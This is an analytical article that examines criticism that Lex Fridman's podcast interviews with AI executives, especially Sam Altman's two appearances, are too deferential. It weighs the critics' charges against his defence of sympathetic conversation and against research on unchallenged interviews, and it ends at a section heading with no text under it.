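# Lex Fridman's interviews with AI company leaders and the charge that they are too soft

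## The podcast, its AI guests and Fridman's case for sympathetic conversation

Lex Fridman is an American computer scientist who hosts the Lex Fridman Podcast, one of the world's most popular interview shows. His interviews usually run roughly two hours or more, and he publishes them with little cutting. His guests have included the heads of leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded xAI. Critics say that Fridman gives these people a very large audience without testing their claims. Fridman and his defenders answer that patient, sympathetic conversation brings out things that hostile questioning does not.

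Fridman grew up in the Soviet Union and moved to the United States at about eleven. He earned a doctorate from Drexel University in 2014, with a dissertation on recognising people by how they use a computer, and joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) the next year. He is now a research scientist at its Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems, as MIT's press office confirmed for *The Idiot* (2025), Columbia Journalism Review's profile of him. Accounts differ on his pay. Business Insider reported in 2023 that he had moved to an unpaid role in 2019. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (July 2025), Fridman said that he had held a paid research post since 2015 but had not actively published research papers since 2020.

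Fridman started the show in April 2018 as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast and talked mostly to scientists and academics. According to Columbia Journalism Review, its audience grew from thousands to millions after a 2019 interview with Musk, who had noticed Fridman's study of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot. Fridman renamed the show in 2020, and AI is now a small part of it. The episode feed of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2026) lists fifty episodes between October 2024 and August 2026. Four were interviews with the head of a major AI developer or of the chipmaker Nvidia (Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Jensen Huang of Nvidia), and more than four were with historians.

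In December 2025 Columbia Journalism Review put the podcast's YouTube audience at close to five million subscribers and close to a billion views. More exact counts are 4.88 million subscribers and 855 million views. These figures exclude people who listen on audio apps.

### The interviews at issue

The dispute over Fridman and AI mainly concerns eleven recordings. Several are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

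| Guest | Date | Approximate length | Main subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | March 2023 | 2 hours 25 minutes | GPT-4, AI safety, AGI |
| Sam Altman | March 2024 | Just under 2 hours | His dismissal and return at OpenAI, Musk's lawsuit, future models |
| Dario Amodei, with his Anthropic colleagues Amanda Askell and Chris Olah | November 2024 | Over 5 hours | The AI model Claude and its character, the growth of AI abilities, safety, how models work inside |
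| Mark Zuckerberg | February 2022 | 2 hours | Virtual worlds, the harms of social media |
| Mark Zuckerberg | June 2023 | 2 hours 40 minutes | Openly released AI models, Meta's products, content moderation |
| Mark Zuckerberg | September 2023 | 1 hour | A conversation held through lifelike avatars in virtual reality |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | Half an hour | Tesla Autopilot |
| Elon Musk | November 2019 | Half an hour | Brain implants, AI, Autopilot |
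| Elon Musk | December 2021 | 2 hours 30 minutes | Space travel, self-driving cars, robots |
| Elon Musk | November 2023 | 2 hours 15 minutes | War, AI, politics, physics, video games |
| Elon Musk, with staff and the first patient of his brain-implant company Neuralink | August 2024 | Over 8 hours, with Musk for about an hour and a half | Brain implants, AI, the future of humanity |

Conversations on the Lex Fridman Podcast wander by design. *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from November 2023, starts with the Roman Empire and goes on to war and conquest. Fridman told Musk that he had first asked Grok, the chatbot Musk's company makes, whether his opening question was a good one.

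### Soft and hard questions

The word "softball" comes up in most of the argument. It describes a question the guest can answer comfortably, without having to defend a disputed claim or act. In an accountability interview, the interviewer presents evidence to a powerful person and tries to make them answer for their claims and conduct. The interviewer does much of this through follow-up questions, which return to points the guest avoided or left unsupported.

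Suppose the head of a bottling company has said publicly that its plant does not pollute the river, but the regulator has fined the plant twice. "What first drew you to the drinks business?" is a softball question. An interviewer who cites the fines and asks how they fit with the public statement is conducting an accountability interview. If the executive replies that everyone at the company loves the river, "But did the plant pollute it?" is a follow-up.

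These definitions don't depend on tone. An interviewer can read out the fines gently and wait for an answer, or be rude for an hour while asking only easy questions. Much of what Fridman says in his own defence concerns manner (respect, patience, the absence of aggression), but a host can keep all of that and still press a point.

### Why Fridman thinks sympathy works

Fridman makes three claims in his defence: guests reveal more of themselves to a sympathetic host, listeners can judge what they hear without the host's help, and a host who is not a journalist does not have a journalist's duties. A listener could accept any one of these claims without the others.

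Fridman argued most fully that guests reveal more in a sympathetic conversation after his interview with Donald Trump in September 2024. In remarks at the end of the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Donald Trump Interview*, he said that political and business leaders are busy and in some cases "super nervous", because journalists out to catch them have hurt them so often. This makes it hard to persuade them and their staff to give up two to five hours. He thinks a good conversation needs that long because length relaxes people, not because there is so much ground to cover. They go off on tangents and banter about details, which is where, he said, "the beautiful complexity of the person" comes out.

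That is a plausible account of how guests lower their guard. It also assumes that a host who presses harder will get fewer guests or less open ones. If that is true, the choice is often between a gentle five-hour interview and no interview at all.

The best short example comes from Fridman's November 2023 conversation with Musk. Near the end, Fridman asked about his inner life, and Musk answered, "My mind is a storm." He said that most people would not want to be him. After a long pause Fridman asked how he was doing. "Overall okay," Musk mumbled. Columbia Journalism Review, in a profile that is otherwise hard on Fridman, described Musk at that moment as delicate and vulnerable. Such an exchange is hard to imagine at a press conference. But it revealed Musk's mood and has no bearing on whether his companies do what he says they do. An interview method could be very good at drawing out a guest's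 feelings and still be poor at establishing whether his claims are true.

Bhaskar Sunkara, the founding editor of the socialist magazine *Jacobin* and president of *The Nation*, makes the claim more carefully. When speakers can talk at length on their own terms, he told Columbia Journalism Review, "one can glean a lot about people's worldviews", and he sees "just as much value in that as a more hostile, combative interview". The worldview of someone who runs an AI company is worth knowing because how Altman or Amodei thinks about power, risk and rivals may well guide decisions that no reporter can ask about yet. BGR's *Lex Fridman Is At The Top Of His Game In New Interview* praised the nearly three-hour conversation with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, on similar grounds, as a chance to hear a leader "unfiltered".

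Saagar Enjeti, a political correspondent who had interviewed Trump four times, gave the best reason for doubt on Fridman's own show. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Saagar Enjeti* episode, he described how closely Trump watched himself whenever a microphone was on, and how completely Trump changed once the talk went off the record. People who reach the top of large organisations have usually had years of practice at guarding themselves this way. A three-hour interview may wear down their guard, or may just give them more time to perform.

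Manolis Kellis, a computational biologist and a colleague of Fridman's at MIT, told the Boston Globe in February 2024: "He's a listener. He's there to learn." Kellis added that Fridman was not pushing an agenda or trying to seem clever. Frank Wilczek, another MIT colleague and a Nobel laureate in physics, told the paper that Fridman was helping people understand science, at a higher intellectual level than many journalists who cover it. Both men have been guests, as Sunkara has. Their praise is credible for the conversations they know best, in which an expert explains a field and has little reason to mislead anyone. A chief executive asked about his own company's safety record may have more reason to do so.

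Fridman also rejects the idea that his gentleness comes from ignorance. On the Lex Fridman Podcast with Hassabis, he said that for many episodes he has to "read, write, and think for 100, 200 or more hours" over weeks or months. In a post that The Deep Dive's *Breaking Down The Hate On Lex Fridman* had reported by spring 2026, he claimed "100+ hours" of research for some conversations and said he tries not to sound showy or combative when recording. He also told listeners in 2024 that he did most of the booking, research and recording himself. The fifty most recent episodes came out about thirteen days apart on average, so spending a hundred hours on every one would mean seven or eight hours of preparation every day. Spending that long on some of them is entirely possible. If he does prepare on that scale, he will often know when a guest's answer is incomplete and have to decide how to respond.

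### When he pushes back

Fridman answered that question in 2021, when he introduced his podcast episode with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for criticising social media. He said he finds it hard when a guest criticises ideas close to his heart. In those cases he offers "a little pushback, but respectfully", then moves on, "trying to have the other person come out looking wiser in the exchange". He does not believe anyone wins a conversation, and he asked listeners not to take his approach for weakness.

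Taken literally, this policy rules out most follow-ups, because Fridman would object once and then let the matter go, whatever the answer was. He described pushing back when a guest attacks something Fridman cares about, which is different from pushing back when a guest says something false or dodges a question.

In practice Fridman sometimes presses his guests. In the Trump interview he asked why Trump had hesitated over releasing documents about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Trump replied that he was not involved and had never been to Epstein's island. Fridman asked why so many powerful people had let Epstein get close to them, then returned to the documents, saying that many people found it strange that no client list was public. Trump said he would be inclined to release the material and would "have no problem with it". Fridman said this was great to hear and asked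 what gave Trump strength when people attacked him. His mild follow-up drew a newsworthy statement of intent, but Trump never explained the hesitation and Fridman did not ask about it again.

### The listener's judgement and the host's duties

Fridman wants to understand who a person is and leaves the audience to decide what is true. Sunkara agrees with this approach, and told Columbia Journalism Review that people are sophisticated enough to hear someone out without being "convinced by the last person they listen to". Introducing the *Eric Weinstein* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021, Fridman said that getting at the truth means taking risks and making mistakes in conversation. He also asked listeners not to close their minds to anyone over a single sentence.

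This position respects the audience and is a fair answer to anyone who thinks listeners must be kept away from bad arguments, but it works best for opinions. A listener can weigh Zuckerberg's reasons for releasing AI models openly by thinking about them. Thinking is not enough to tell whether an executive has described a board meeting truthfully, and if the host knows of relevant evidence and does not raise it, the listener may never learn that there was anything to weigh. Fridman does supply some of what is missing through other guests. In 2023, the year he interviewed Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, he also went to the West Bank to talk to Palestinians, and in February 2025 and February 2026 he gave whole episodes to analysts and researchers from outside the big AI companies. That helps regular listeners, but someone who comes only for Altman does not hear those other guests.

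The claim about duties rests on how Fridman describes himself. "I'm not a journalist nor a documentary filmmaker," he has told listeners, "just a fellow human being" who tries to understand other people and sometimes brings a camera. His model comes from *The Idiot*, which he called his favourite book by Dostoevsky in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Michael Malice* (2021) episode. Elsewhere he has said, "I see myself as The Idiot and an idiot." The novel's hero, Prince Myshkin, is a guileless young man among worldly, scheming people. They take him for a fool, but he understands them better than they expect. The model is awkward in one respect, since the prince's kindness averts none of the disasters around him. In *Author Archives*, the transcripts on his own website, Fridman introduced Netanyahu by calling himself "under-qualified and under-skilled" for such conversations and saying he believed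 they could remind people of their common humanity.

Fridman's second model for interviewing leaders is the historian. In his podcast interview with Trump, he said that he tries to put on his "historian hat" because angry crowds and clickbait journalists chase daily disputes that will mostly be forgotten, while a historian hopes to capture the few true ideas that last. He named William Shirer, the American reporter who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich*, and defended him against academics who thought he editorialised too much. But Shirer judged the people he wrote about and compared their statements with captured documents. Fridman's recordings will be a good source for historians who want to know what the leaders of AI companies believed in 2023 and 2024. Those historians will also want to know what each leader promised and whether they kept their promises.

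By saying "I'm not a journalist," Fridman at least gives listeners fair warning that nobody has checked what the guest is about to say. When the guest runs one of the most powerful companies in the world and millions of people are listening, whether that warning is enough depends on what Fridman owes his audience, not on his temperament.

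## The critics' case and the replies to it

Fridman's critics think he should do more than warn his listeners. They make four charges: he defers to his guests, he gives executives a way to avoid reporters, he attracts famous guests by treating them gently, and he helps spread hype, meaning claims about a technology's power or future that go beyond the evidence offered for them. Much of this criticism is about his interviews with politicians, and some of it applies less well to his interviews with the heads of AI companies.

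### Deference

Nathan J. Robinson, who edits the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, made an early version of the case in January 2023. He complained that Fridman's right-leaning guests far outnumbered leftists, and that a host who stays neutral towards everyone leaves falsehoods unchallenged. He did not accuse Fridman of pushing a political line, and wrote that he "seems genuine in his desire to empathetically understand leftists". He also credited Fridman for inviting Noam Chomsky and hosting a debate on climate policy.

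In 2025 Robinson told Columbia Journalism Review that a host has a moral duty to know the subject and challenge false statements, because otherwise guests can spread propaganda "that your audience won't necessarily realize is propaganda". This is a good answer to Fridman's trust in his listeners.

Maddy Crowell, who wrote the magazine's profile, gave examples. Fridman was silent when Netanyahu defended Israeli settlements in the West Bank as a right to an "ancestral homeland". He nodded along when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the CIA the world's biggest funder of journalism, and again when India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called the RSS a "sacred organization". Crowell holds the RSS, a Hindu-nationalist movement, responsible for mob attacks on minorities. When Trump called Kamala Harris a communist, Fridman objected that many listeners, himself included, did not think she was one. Trump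 then said she was a Marxist. Fridman replied that her father was the Marxist, but The New Yorker spoke to her father and found that this was also false.

Helen Lewis argued in The Atlantic in September 2024 that Fridman "does not maintain even a thin veneer of journalistic detachment". Fridman is a friend of Trump's daughter Ivanka and her husband, Jared Kushner, and spent Thanksgiving 2023 at their house. Lewis wrote that in his interview with Trump he let false claims about an incident at Arlington National Cemetery pass, but spoke up to defend the podcaster Joe Rogan, another friend. Her example is political, but the point also applies to one AI leader, Musk. In August 2023, three months before interviewing Musk for the fourth time, Fridman posted that he had celebrated his birthday with "amazing friends", and named Musk among them. Fridman could still ask Musk hard questions, but the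 friendship gives listeners reason to wonder which ones he would rather not ask.

The label that stuck came from The Verge in December 2023, when Elizabeth Lopatto called Fridman "a softball interviewer" in passing in *Jeff Bezos wants Elon Musk to know Blue Origin is serious now*. The article was about Bezos's rocket company, not AI, but it showed what a better-prepared interviewer could have asked. Bezos told Fridman that space had room for many winners, but Lopatto pointed out that Blue Origin had sued the US government over a contract that went to Musk's SpaceX, and lost. Bezos also said he often spoke last in meetings to avoid swaying his staff. Lopatto recalled that he had been known to ask them, "Are you lazy or just incompetent?" She learned a good deal from the interview, which she read as a warning to SpaceX, because she already knew the history.

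Some evidence also supports Fridman's defenders. Robinson has said of the 2022 interview with Ye, the rapper formerly known as Kanye West, that if an anti-Semite is not angry with you by the end, you have probably interviewed him badly. Fridman does fairly well by that standard. The Forward reported that he tried several times to counter Ye's antisemitism. He compared one remark to the propaganda of Joseph Goebbels, called another "a dog whistle", and warned that angry people might act on such talk. Ye shouted that he did not trust him. The interview shows that Fridman, who is Jewish, can argue with a guest when the subject matters to him personally, but he may not feel as strongly about an AI company's broken promise.

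Fridman has also given listeners critical context outside the interviews themselves. When he introduced Netanyahu in July 2023, he described the mass protests against the government's judicial reform, called the reform a "bold accumulation of power", and promised to interview people who harshly disagreed. But a guest does not have to answer criticism made in an introduction, and the Israeli newspaper Haaretz still faulted Fridman for failing to challenge what Netanyahu said.

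Professional journalists have not settled how hard to press an interviewee. Clayman (2002), in *Dilemmas of Neutralism*, describes how interviewers are supposed to challenge misleading and self-serving remarks while also staying neutral, which is hard to reconcile with persistent attack. When the television anchor Dan Rather pressed Vice President George Bush about the Iran-Contra affair, critics said he had acted as a prosecutor rather than a journalist. A host who holds back may reasonably worry about losing neutrality, but that worry doesn't excuse leaving out the question altogether.

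The Deep Dive notes that the criticism grew much sharper once Fridman's guests included Trump, Modi and Netanyahu as well as coders and scientists. A politician's false statement often contradicts a public record that any host could look up, whereas an AI executive may be describing unreleased models or private board meetings, and a host may have no way to catch an error on the spot. But Fridman has built machine-learning systems himself and is much better equipped to question Amodei about AI than Modi about Hindu nationalism, so ignorance is a weaker excuse in his AI interviews.

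### A safe channel for executives

In an April 2023 Business Insider article, Julia Black wrote that Fridman's podcast had become a "safe space for the anti-woke tech elite". She said that he used his MIT connection to gain access and based his work on the idea that people can be trusted to improve themselves with technology. A host who holds that view suits people who sell technology. Black wrote that Fridman, whom Musk had helped to make famous, had "the support of some very powerful people".

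Ellen Huet of Bloomberg put the charge in more general terms at the end of March 2024, the month of Fridman's second interview with Altman. She wrote about "going direct", the practice of reaching the public through friendly or company-owned channels instead of reporters. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) quoted her description of the ideal interviewer for this purpose as someone who "offers a platform", may even be a technology insider, and "isn't a journalist". Talking Biz News quoted a passage that also mentions the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Bill Gates, whose own show had Altman as one of its first guests. Companies have had less success building such outlets themselves, so an independent host with a loyal audience is worth more to them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched an optimistic technology site, Future.com, in 2021, and it lasted about a year.

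Richard Edelman, chief executive of the public relations firm Edelman, has described the same practice approvingly. In a guide to the new technology media, he wrote that important companies now favoured podcasters over reporters. He ranked Fridman first among the podcasters, with almost 3.5 million viewers or listeners a month, and named Musk, Zuckerberg, Hassabis and Altman among his guests. One technology PR executive told Edelman that Fridman's show was the place to reach engineers and "tech intellectuals". A journalist at a large news organisation, who admitted to competing with podcasters for the same audience, told him that they "don't ask tough questions" and that their shows are safe for prominent people.

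This evidence is useful because it comes from people whose job is to place executives, and because it concerns AI leaders by name. It shows that companies find the podcast valuable, but it doesn't establish why. The PR executive spoke of the audience, and a company might reasonably want to explain a technical product to engineers for two hours. Edelman's list also includes journalists known for being tougher, among them Kara Swisher and the hosts of The New York Times's Hard Fork, and Altman has been on Swisher's show. Going direct does the most harm when it replaces those interviews. Crowell asked what incentive leaders have to submit to serious questioning if they can polish their image in front of a larger audience on softball podcasts.

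### Access as payment

"This is not journalism—it is glorified PR," Siobhan McHugh, who studies podcasts at the University of Wollongong in Australia, told Columbia Journalism Review. She described how the arrangement could sustain itself. Fridman gains access to important people by letting them present the sides of themselves they want to show. Their fame brings him more listeners, and the bigger audience attracts the next guest, so no one has to strike a deal. McHugh allowed that listeners could still gain some insight from the podcast.

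Guests notice how Fridman treats them. Modi thanked Fridman for trying "to deeply understand India" rather than simply interviewing him. Trump, comparing podcasts with traditional television, told Fridman that "these platforms are starting to dominate". Neither remark proves that gentle questions attracted the guest, because a very large audience would attract both men anyway. McHugh's account is plausible, but it needs an example of a guest who chose Fridman over a tougher interviewer because his questions were gentler.

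Fridman's defenders usually accept most of what she says but argue that a host who asks tougher questions risks losing his guests. Altman could instead have gone on the All-In Podcast, where he has been a guest and whose four hosts are technology investors. An executive could also choose the a16z Podcast, which Andreessen Horowitz produces and which has nearly two million listeners. The defenders consider an independent host who asks some good questions an improvement on either show.

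The need for access excuses soft questions only to the extent that tougher ones would drive guests away, and nobody outside the booking process knows how often they would. Altman's appearance on Swisher's show suggests that at least some executives will face a journalist. Trump sat through Fridman's questions about Epstein on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When Fridman told him that some people call him a fascist, Trump replied that this made it all right to call them communists, and kept talking. In 2019 Fridman needed Musk far more than Musk needed him, but an executive who refuses him now gives up an audience of millions, so he could risk pressing guests a little further than he used to.

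### The conventional press as a comparison

Critics of Fridman's podcast often compare it with an ideal of journalism that much of the press doesn't meet. Karl Bode, a freelance technology reporter, criticized the press for this in *The Problem with "CEO Said a Thing" Journalism w/ Karl Bode*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. He described articles that repeat whatever a chief executive has just said, without giving any history or asking an outside expert whether it is plausible, even if the executive has been wrong for ten years. He named Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg among those who benefit. Bode also thinks that executives choose which reporters to talk to "because they know that reporter won't really push them", and he accused Swisher of being too cosy with Musk and Altman.

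If Bode is right, reporters face an access trade-off too, so an executive who turns down Fridman will not necessarily meet a tougher interviewer. News outlets also report what guests say on podcasts, so many people who never listen to one will read those remarks. The day after Fridman's interview with Bezos came out, Fortune (2023) published a news story that led with Bezos's wish for Blue Origin to move faster and gave bringing urgency to Blue Origin as his "primary reason" for leaving the top job at Amazon.

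But Bode's argument only partly defends Fridman. Bode was attacking uncritical repetition in general, so his objection also applies to a two-hour interview with few challenges. His remedy takes little effort. A reporter can add a paragraph on the executive's past promises or telephone an academic, and Fridman could similarly read out an old prediction and ask what went wrong. Bode also called The New Yorker's investigation of Altman excellent, though he thought it buried some of its main points. A reporter on such a piece can ask other people for their accounts of events, which a host cannot do in the middle of an interview.

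### Hype

Few published critics say that Fridman's AI interviews in particular spread hype. An unnamed AI researcher told Black that Fridman might have "abandoned academic rigor in pursuit of fame", but the researcher was judging Fridman's own work, at a time when other researchers were attacking his study of Tesla drivers. Lopatto was writing about rockets when she warned readers that a product is "vaporware til it ships". Bode's examples do include AI, but there he was mocking the press for solemnly reporting that AI will be sentient in three weeks if the speaker gets a billion dollars.

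The charge has to be put together from these pieces, and it is serious. Paris Marx, the host of Tech Won't Save Us, told Bode that Musk's grand ideas help raise the value of his companies whether or not he delivers them. The same could hold for an AI company that needs large sums from investors. Its chief executive benefits from a bold forecast as soon as he makes it, and the company has the investors' money before anyone can check whether he was right. A host who asks about the future and sounds thrilled by the answer adds to the effect.

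A defender can reply that a bold forecast is not necessarily hype. AI has moved quickly, and a host who scoffed at every large claim would also have misled his listeners. He can instead ask for the evidence, a date, and a result that would show the guest to be wrong. He can also ask, without hostility, what the guest expected two years ago.

### Does tough questioning change what audiences believe?

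This dispute matters more if an interviewer's questions affect what listeners think. Bolet and Foos (2025), in *Media Platforming and the Normalisation of Extreme Right Views*, tested this with real interviews of far-right activists that Sky News had broadcast in 2018. They randomly assigned nationally representative samples of 5,062 Australians and 5,482 Britons to hear either a weather report or an interview clip of about two minutes. In the clips played to Australians, the interviewer did not challenge the activist. Some Britons heard the activist Tommy Robinson unchallenged, and others heard the same statements with the journalist's objections left in, such as a request for his source.

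People who heard an unchallenged interview agreed with the activist's statements 3 to 5 percentage points more than people who heard the weather. The British clip produced no such rise when the journalist's objections were left in. Compared with the weather group, listeners rated Robinson's statements as more accurate when nobody challenged him and less accurate when the journalist did. About 34 per cent of those who heard him unchallenged called him respectable, compared with 27 per cent of those who heard the objections.

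The unchallenged British clip raised people's estimate of how many others agreed with Robinson by 6 points, and the challenged one still raised it by 2. Telling people that the clip came from a YouTube channel rather than Sky News made no significant difference to how much they agreed with him, so a podcast host can't assume that an informal format makes his interviews harmless.

Other experiments give reasons to be wary of open hostility. Babad (2005), in *The Psychological Price of Media Bias*, showed people versions of a political interview that differed only in whether the interviewer's manner was friendly or hostile. The hostile manner lowered viewers' opinion of the politician, while the friendly one had comparatively little effect. The result was similar when the guest was described as a professor. Because the politician behaved the same way in every version, the lower rating supports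 Fridman's view that aggression can be unfair to a guest.

An aggressive interview can also help the guest. *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews*, from the University of Georgia's Grady College, reports experiments in which viewers who already thought the media hostile sided with the politician. In one, a CNN interviewer accused a Republican of deception, and the Republican gained among voters who distrusted the media. Judging by the comments under his videos, many of Fridman's listeners seem to share that distrust. They might well dismiss a newspaper reporter's attack on Altman, but they would find it harder to dismiss a calm question from Fridman, whom they trust. This may be the best argument for his asking it.

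None of these experiments concerns technology executives. A two-minute clip about immigration also differs greatly from a two-hour interview about AI, and Bolet and Foos measured opinions immediately after people listened, so they could not tell how long the effects lasted. Their result on accuracy carries over best. Listeners used the journalist's objections to judge whether a factual claim was true, and they would presumably do the same with a claim about a company's safety testing.

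### Four checks for an interview

The charges and replies lead to four questions that anyone can put to a transcript.

1. Did he raise the strongest criticism known at the time? The date matters, because it would be unfair to blame Fridman for missing something that came out a year later. A vague mention of "critics" counts for less than a specific fact that the guest has to explain.

2. Did he follow up? The single polite objection that Fridman promised in 2021 is not enough if the guest then changes the subject.

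3. Did he add praise or claims of his own? Compliments to a guest are part of his manner and often harmless. They matter more when they vouch for something in dispute, such as a company's honesty or the power of its next product. His line about Harris's father shows that a host can also introduce an error himself.

4. What new information came out? This is where the case for sympathetic conversation can win. A gentle interview that produces an admission, a firm prediction or a clear account of how a leader makes decisions has given the public something it can use later, including against the guest. Repeated talking points do not count, however relaxed the guest was when he delivered them.

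## The two Sam Altman interviews

Sam Altman has been on the podcast twice. The first interview, in March 2023, came six days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and much of the conversation was about what the model could do. By the second, in March 2024, OpenAI's board had fired Altman, who returned within a week, and Elon Musk was suing the company. The second interview is the harder test of Fridman's method because Altman had a specific accusation to answer.

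### March 2023: GPT-4, safety and the nonprofit

In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Fridman praises OpenAI before Altman speaks, calling its products "some of the greatest breakthroughs" in the history of AI, computing "and humanity in general". He also warns that a superintelligent system could destroy civilisation, and says that conversations like this one are about the institutions that "check, and balance this power". That is a demanding standard for an interview, and he then says he is honoured to know Altman and many of his staff.

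The podcast's published chapter times list about twenty minutes of the episode under AI safety, starting at 27:07. Fridman had read the system card, OpenAI's document on GPT-4's risks, and quoted from it. In one test, the model was asked for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not take down. The released model still wrote a sentence declaring dislike of people who follow Judaism. Fridman had OpenAI's own evidence of a failure, but said he was "not even sure if that's a bad output", since it at least made the intention plain. He didn't ask why OpenAI had released the model with that fault.

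Altman said he wanted alignment, meaning how well a model does what people intend, to improve faster than the model's abilities. Fridman did not ask how OpenAI measured either, but he raised the most serious criticism, citing Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AI will probably kill everyone. When Fridman asked him to make the best case for it, Altman said there was "some chance of that" and recommended one of Yudkowsky's blog posts instead of explaining the argument. But he said clearly that he did not think "we have yet discovered a way to align a super powerful system", a statement readers can compare with OpenAI's later releases.

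The questions on company structure, from 1:17:38, went less well. Altman said that OpenAI's nonprofit was "still fully in charge" of a subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. Fridman pointed out that the cap had been 100 times the investment and that AGI could make far more. Altman agreed. Fridman then asked how OpenAI would compete with Google and Meta, skipping the obvious question of whether a nonprofit board could really hold back investors with that much at stake. Later he asked whether Microsoft's reported $10 billion investment brought pressure to make money. Altman mentioned "control provisions" that Microsoft had accepted, but never explained what they were. Fridman concluded on his behalf that these kept "the capitalist imperative" away from the development of AI, and turned to what Altman had learned from Microsoft's chief executive.

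Altman asked the sharpest question in that part of the interview. He had asked whether OpenAI should release GPT-4 openly, and Fridman said no, "because I know people at OpenAI". "What does knowing the people at OpenAI have to do with it?" Altman asked. Fridman answered that they were good people. He also stated the objection to his own answer, that anyone who didn't know them might worry about a few people holding such a powerful technology.

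On jobs, Fridman followed up well. He asked whether the world would need far fewer programmers if GPT-4 made him ten times more productive. Altman thought the world would use more code instead. Fridman then asked whether lost jobs worried him. Altman said they did, and that customer service might have "way fewer jobs" "relatively soon". About a minute later, he said he was not nervous at all about a move to very different and better work. Fridman went on to universal basic income without asking how soon the customer service jobs would go or what would happen to call-centre workers in the meantime.

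In the interview, Altman also mentioned the rumour that GPT-4 had 100 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Fridman said it came from a presentation in which he compared language models with the human brain. He blamed journalists for taking a snapshot out of context, but admitted he should have written "GPT-N" instead of "GPT-4" and said he felt horrible about it.

### The firing

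OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 because, according to the company's announcement, he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. That was the strongest known criticism of him in March 2024, and it came from the people responsible for supervising him.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Fridman began by asking Altman to "take me through" the OpenAI board saga (00:01:05). Altman described it as painful, chaotic and shameful, but also full of love from friends and colleagues. Fridman asked how rigorous the board's deliberation had been, or whether a few conversations had just escalated (00:06:01). Altman replied that the directors were "well-meaning people on the whole" who had made poor decisions under pressure. Fridman asked whether they had had too much power. Altman said that a nonprofit's board doesn't "really answer to anyone but themselves",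 and that he would like OpenAI's to answer to the world as a whole.

These questions are reasonable, but in all of them Fridman treats the board's conduct as what needs explaining. He did bring up criticism of the new board, saying he had heard many people object to Larry Summers, the former US treasury secretary (00:08:31). He did not say what they objected to, so Altman could talk about how he and the old directors had chosen Summers during a tense weekend, and say that the old directors had suggested him.

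A better opening came a few minutes later, after Fridman asked about the psychological low points and whether Altman had considered disappearing into the Amazon to take ayahuasca. Altman said in his reply that on the Friday he "really couldn't get much in the way of answers" from the board. Fridman could have asked what he made of the explanation the board had given in its public announcement. Instead he said, "So you've accepted the death of this", and asked whether Altman had been able to sleep.

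At 00:17:58 Altman objected that Fridman had wanted to spend twenty minutes on one dramatic weekend, when OpenAI was "really about the other seven years". Fridman replied that human civilisation isn't about the Nazi invasion of the Soviet Union either, but people study it because extremes show something about human nature. He then spent six more minutes on Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined in the firing, and on whether Altman now trusted people less. Altman said he did, and that he disliked the change.

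Fridman was persistent. He kept Altman on an unwelcome subject for more than 23 minutes and returned to it later, teasing him about blocking out the memory. But neither man mentioned the board's accusation that Altman had not been candid, whether in that word or in others. A listener who knew nothing about the case would have concluded that inexperienced directors had panicked.

Fridman needed no inside knowledge to ask Altman what the old board meant when it said he wasn't candid. On 8 March 2024, the day OpenAI named the new directors Fridman mentioned, it also published the outcome of a law firm's review of the firing. According to OpenAI, the review found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman therefore had a good answer available. The question would have been fair, and Fridman could have asked it gently.

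### Copyright, GPT-4 and the lawsuit

At 00:40:05 Fridman asked whether training AI on copyrighted work is or should be fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Altman said the question "behind that question" was whether people who create valuable data deserve payment, and he thought they did. Fridman compared this to the music industry's move from CDs to Napster to Spotify. At 00:41:31 he said that artists were frightened by Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and Altman replied that photography had frightened artists too. Altman never answered the legal question, although OpenAI had said publicly two months earlier, in its reply to a lawsuit by The New York Times, that training on public internet material is fair use. Fridman could have read that out and asked how it fitted with Altman's view that "people have got to get paid".

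An interview from the same month shows that a simple follow-up question can be enough to press an AI executive. Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, what data had trained Sora. Murati said publicly available and licensed data. Stern asked whether that included YouTube videos, and Murati said she wasn't sure. Fridman asked Altman how much of the training was self-supervised and whether OpenAI might share more details, but he didn't ask whose videos it had used.

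Fridman called GPT-4 amazing and "historically impressive", and asked which of its abilities impressed Altman most. "I think it kind of sucks," Altman said (00:45:06). He was to some extent declining an easy question, but he was also promoting the next product, because he went on to say that he expected the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 to match the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Fridman asked for "the most glorious ways" in which GPT-4 fell short, and Altman talked about using it to brainstorm. Ten minutes later, Fridman made the more useful point that he had to check GPT-4's answers for invented facts, and that people would check less as the model improved. Altman replied that users understood the problem better than they get credit for.

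Fridman began well on Musk's lawsuit by asking Altman to what degree Musk had a point (00:24:39). Altman conceded that OpenAI's structure, after years of patching, looked "eyebrow-raising, to say the least". He also said that Musk had wanted total control of OpenAI or a merger with Tesla. But at 00:30:23 Fridman said, "I don't think the lawsuit is legally serious." He isn't a lawyer and gave no reason, yet he supported his guest's side of an ongoing dispute. He was in an awkward position, since he called Musk "our mutual friend", and he soon said he hoped the two men could have an amicable relationship that month.

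The friendly interview still drew out remarks that Musk's lawyers might have welcomed. Altman said he would strongly discourage any new company from starting as a nonprofit and adding a for-profit arm later. He said OpenAI's founders would have chosen to be for-profit from the start if they had known what was coming (00:33:09).

### Q*, GPT-5 and trusting Altman with AGI

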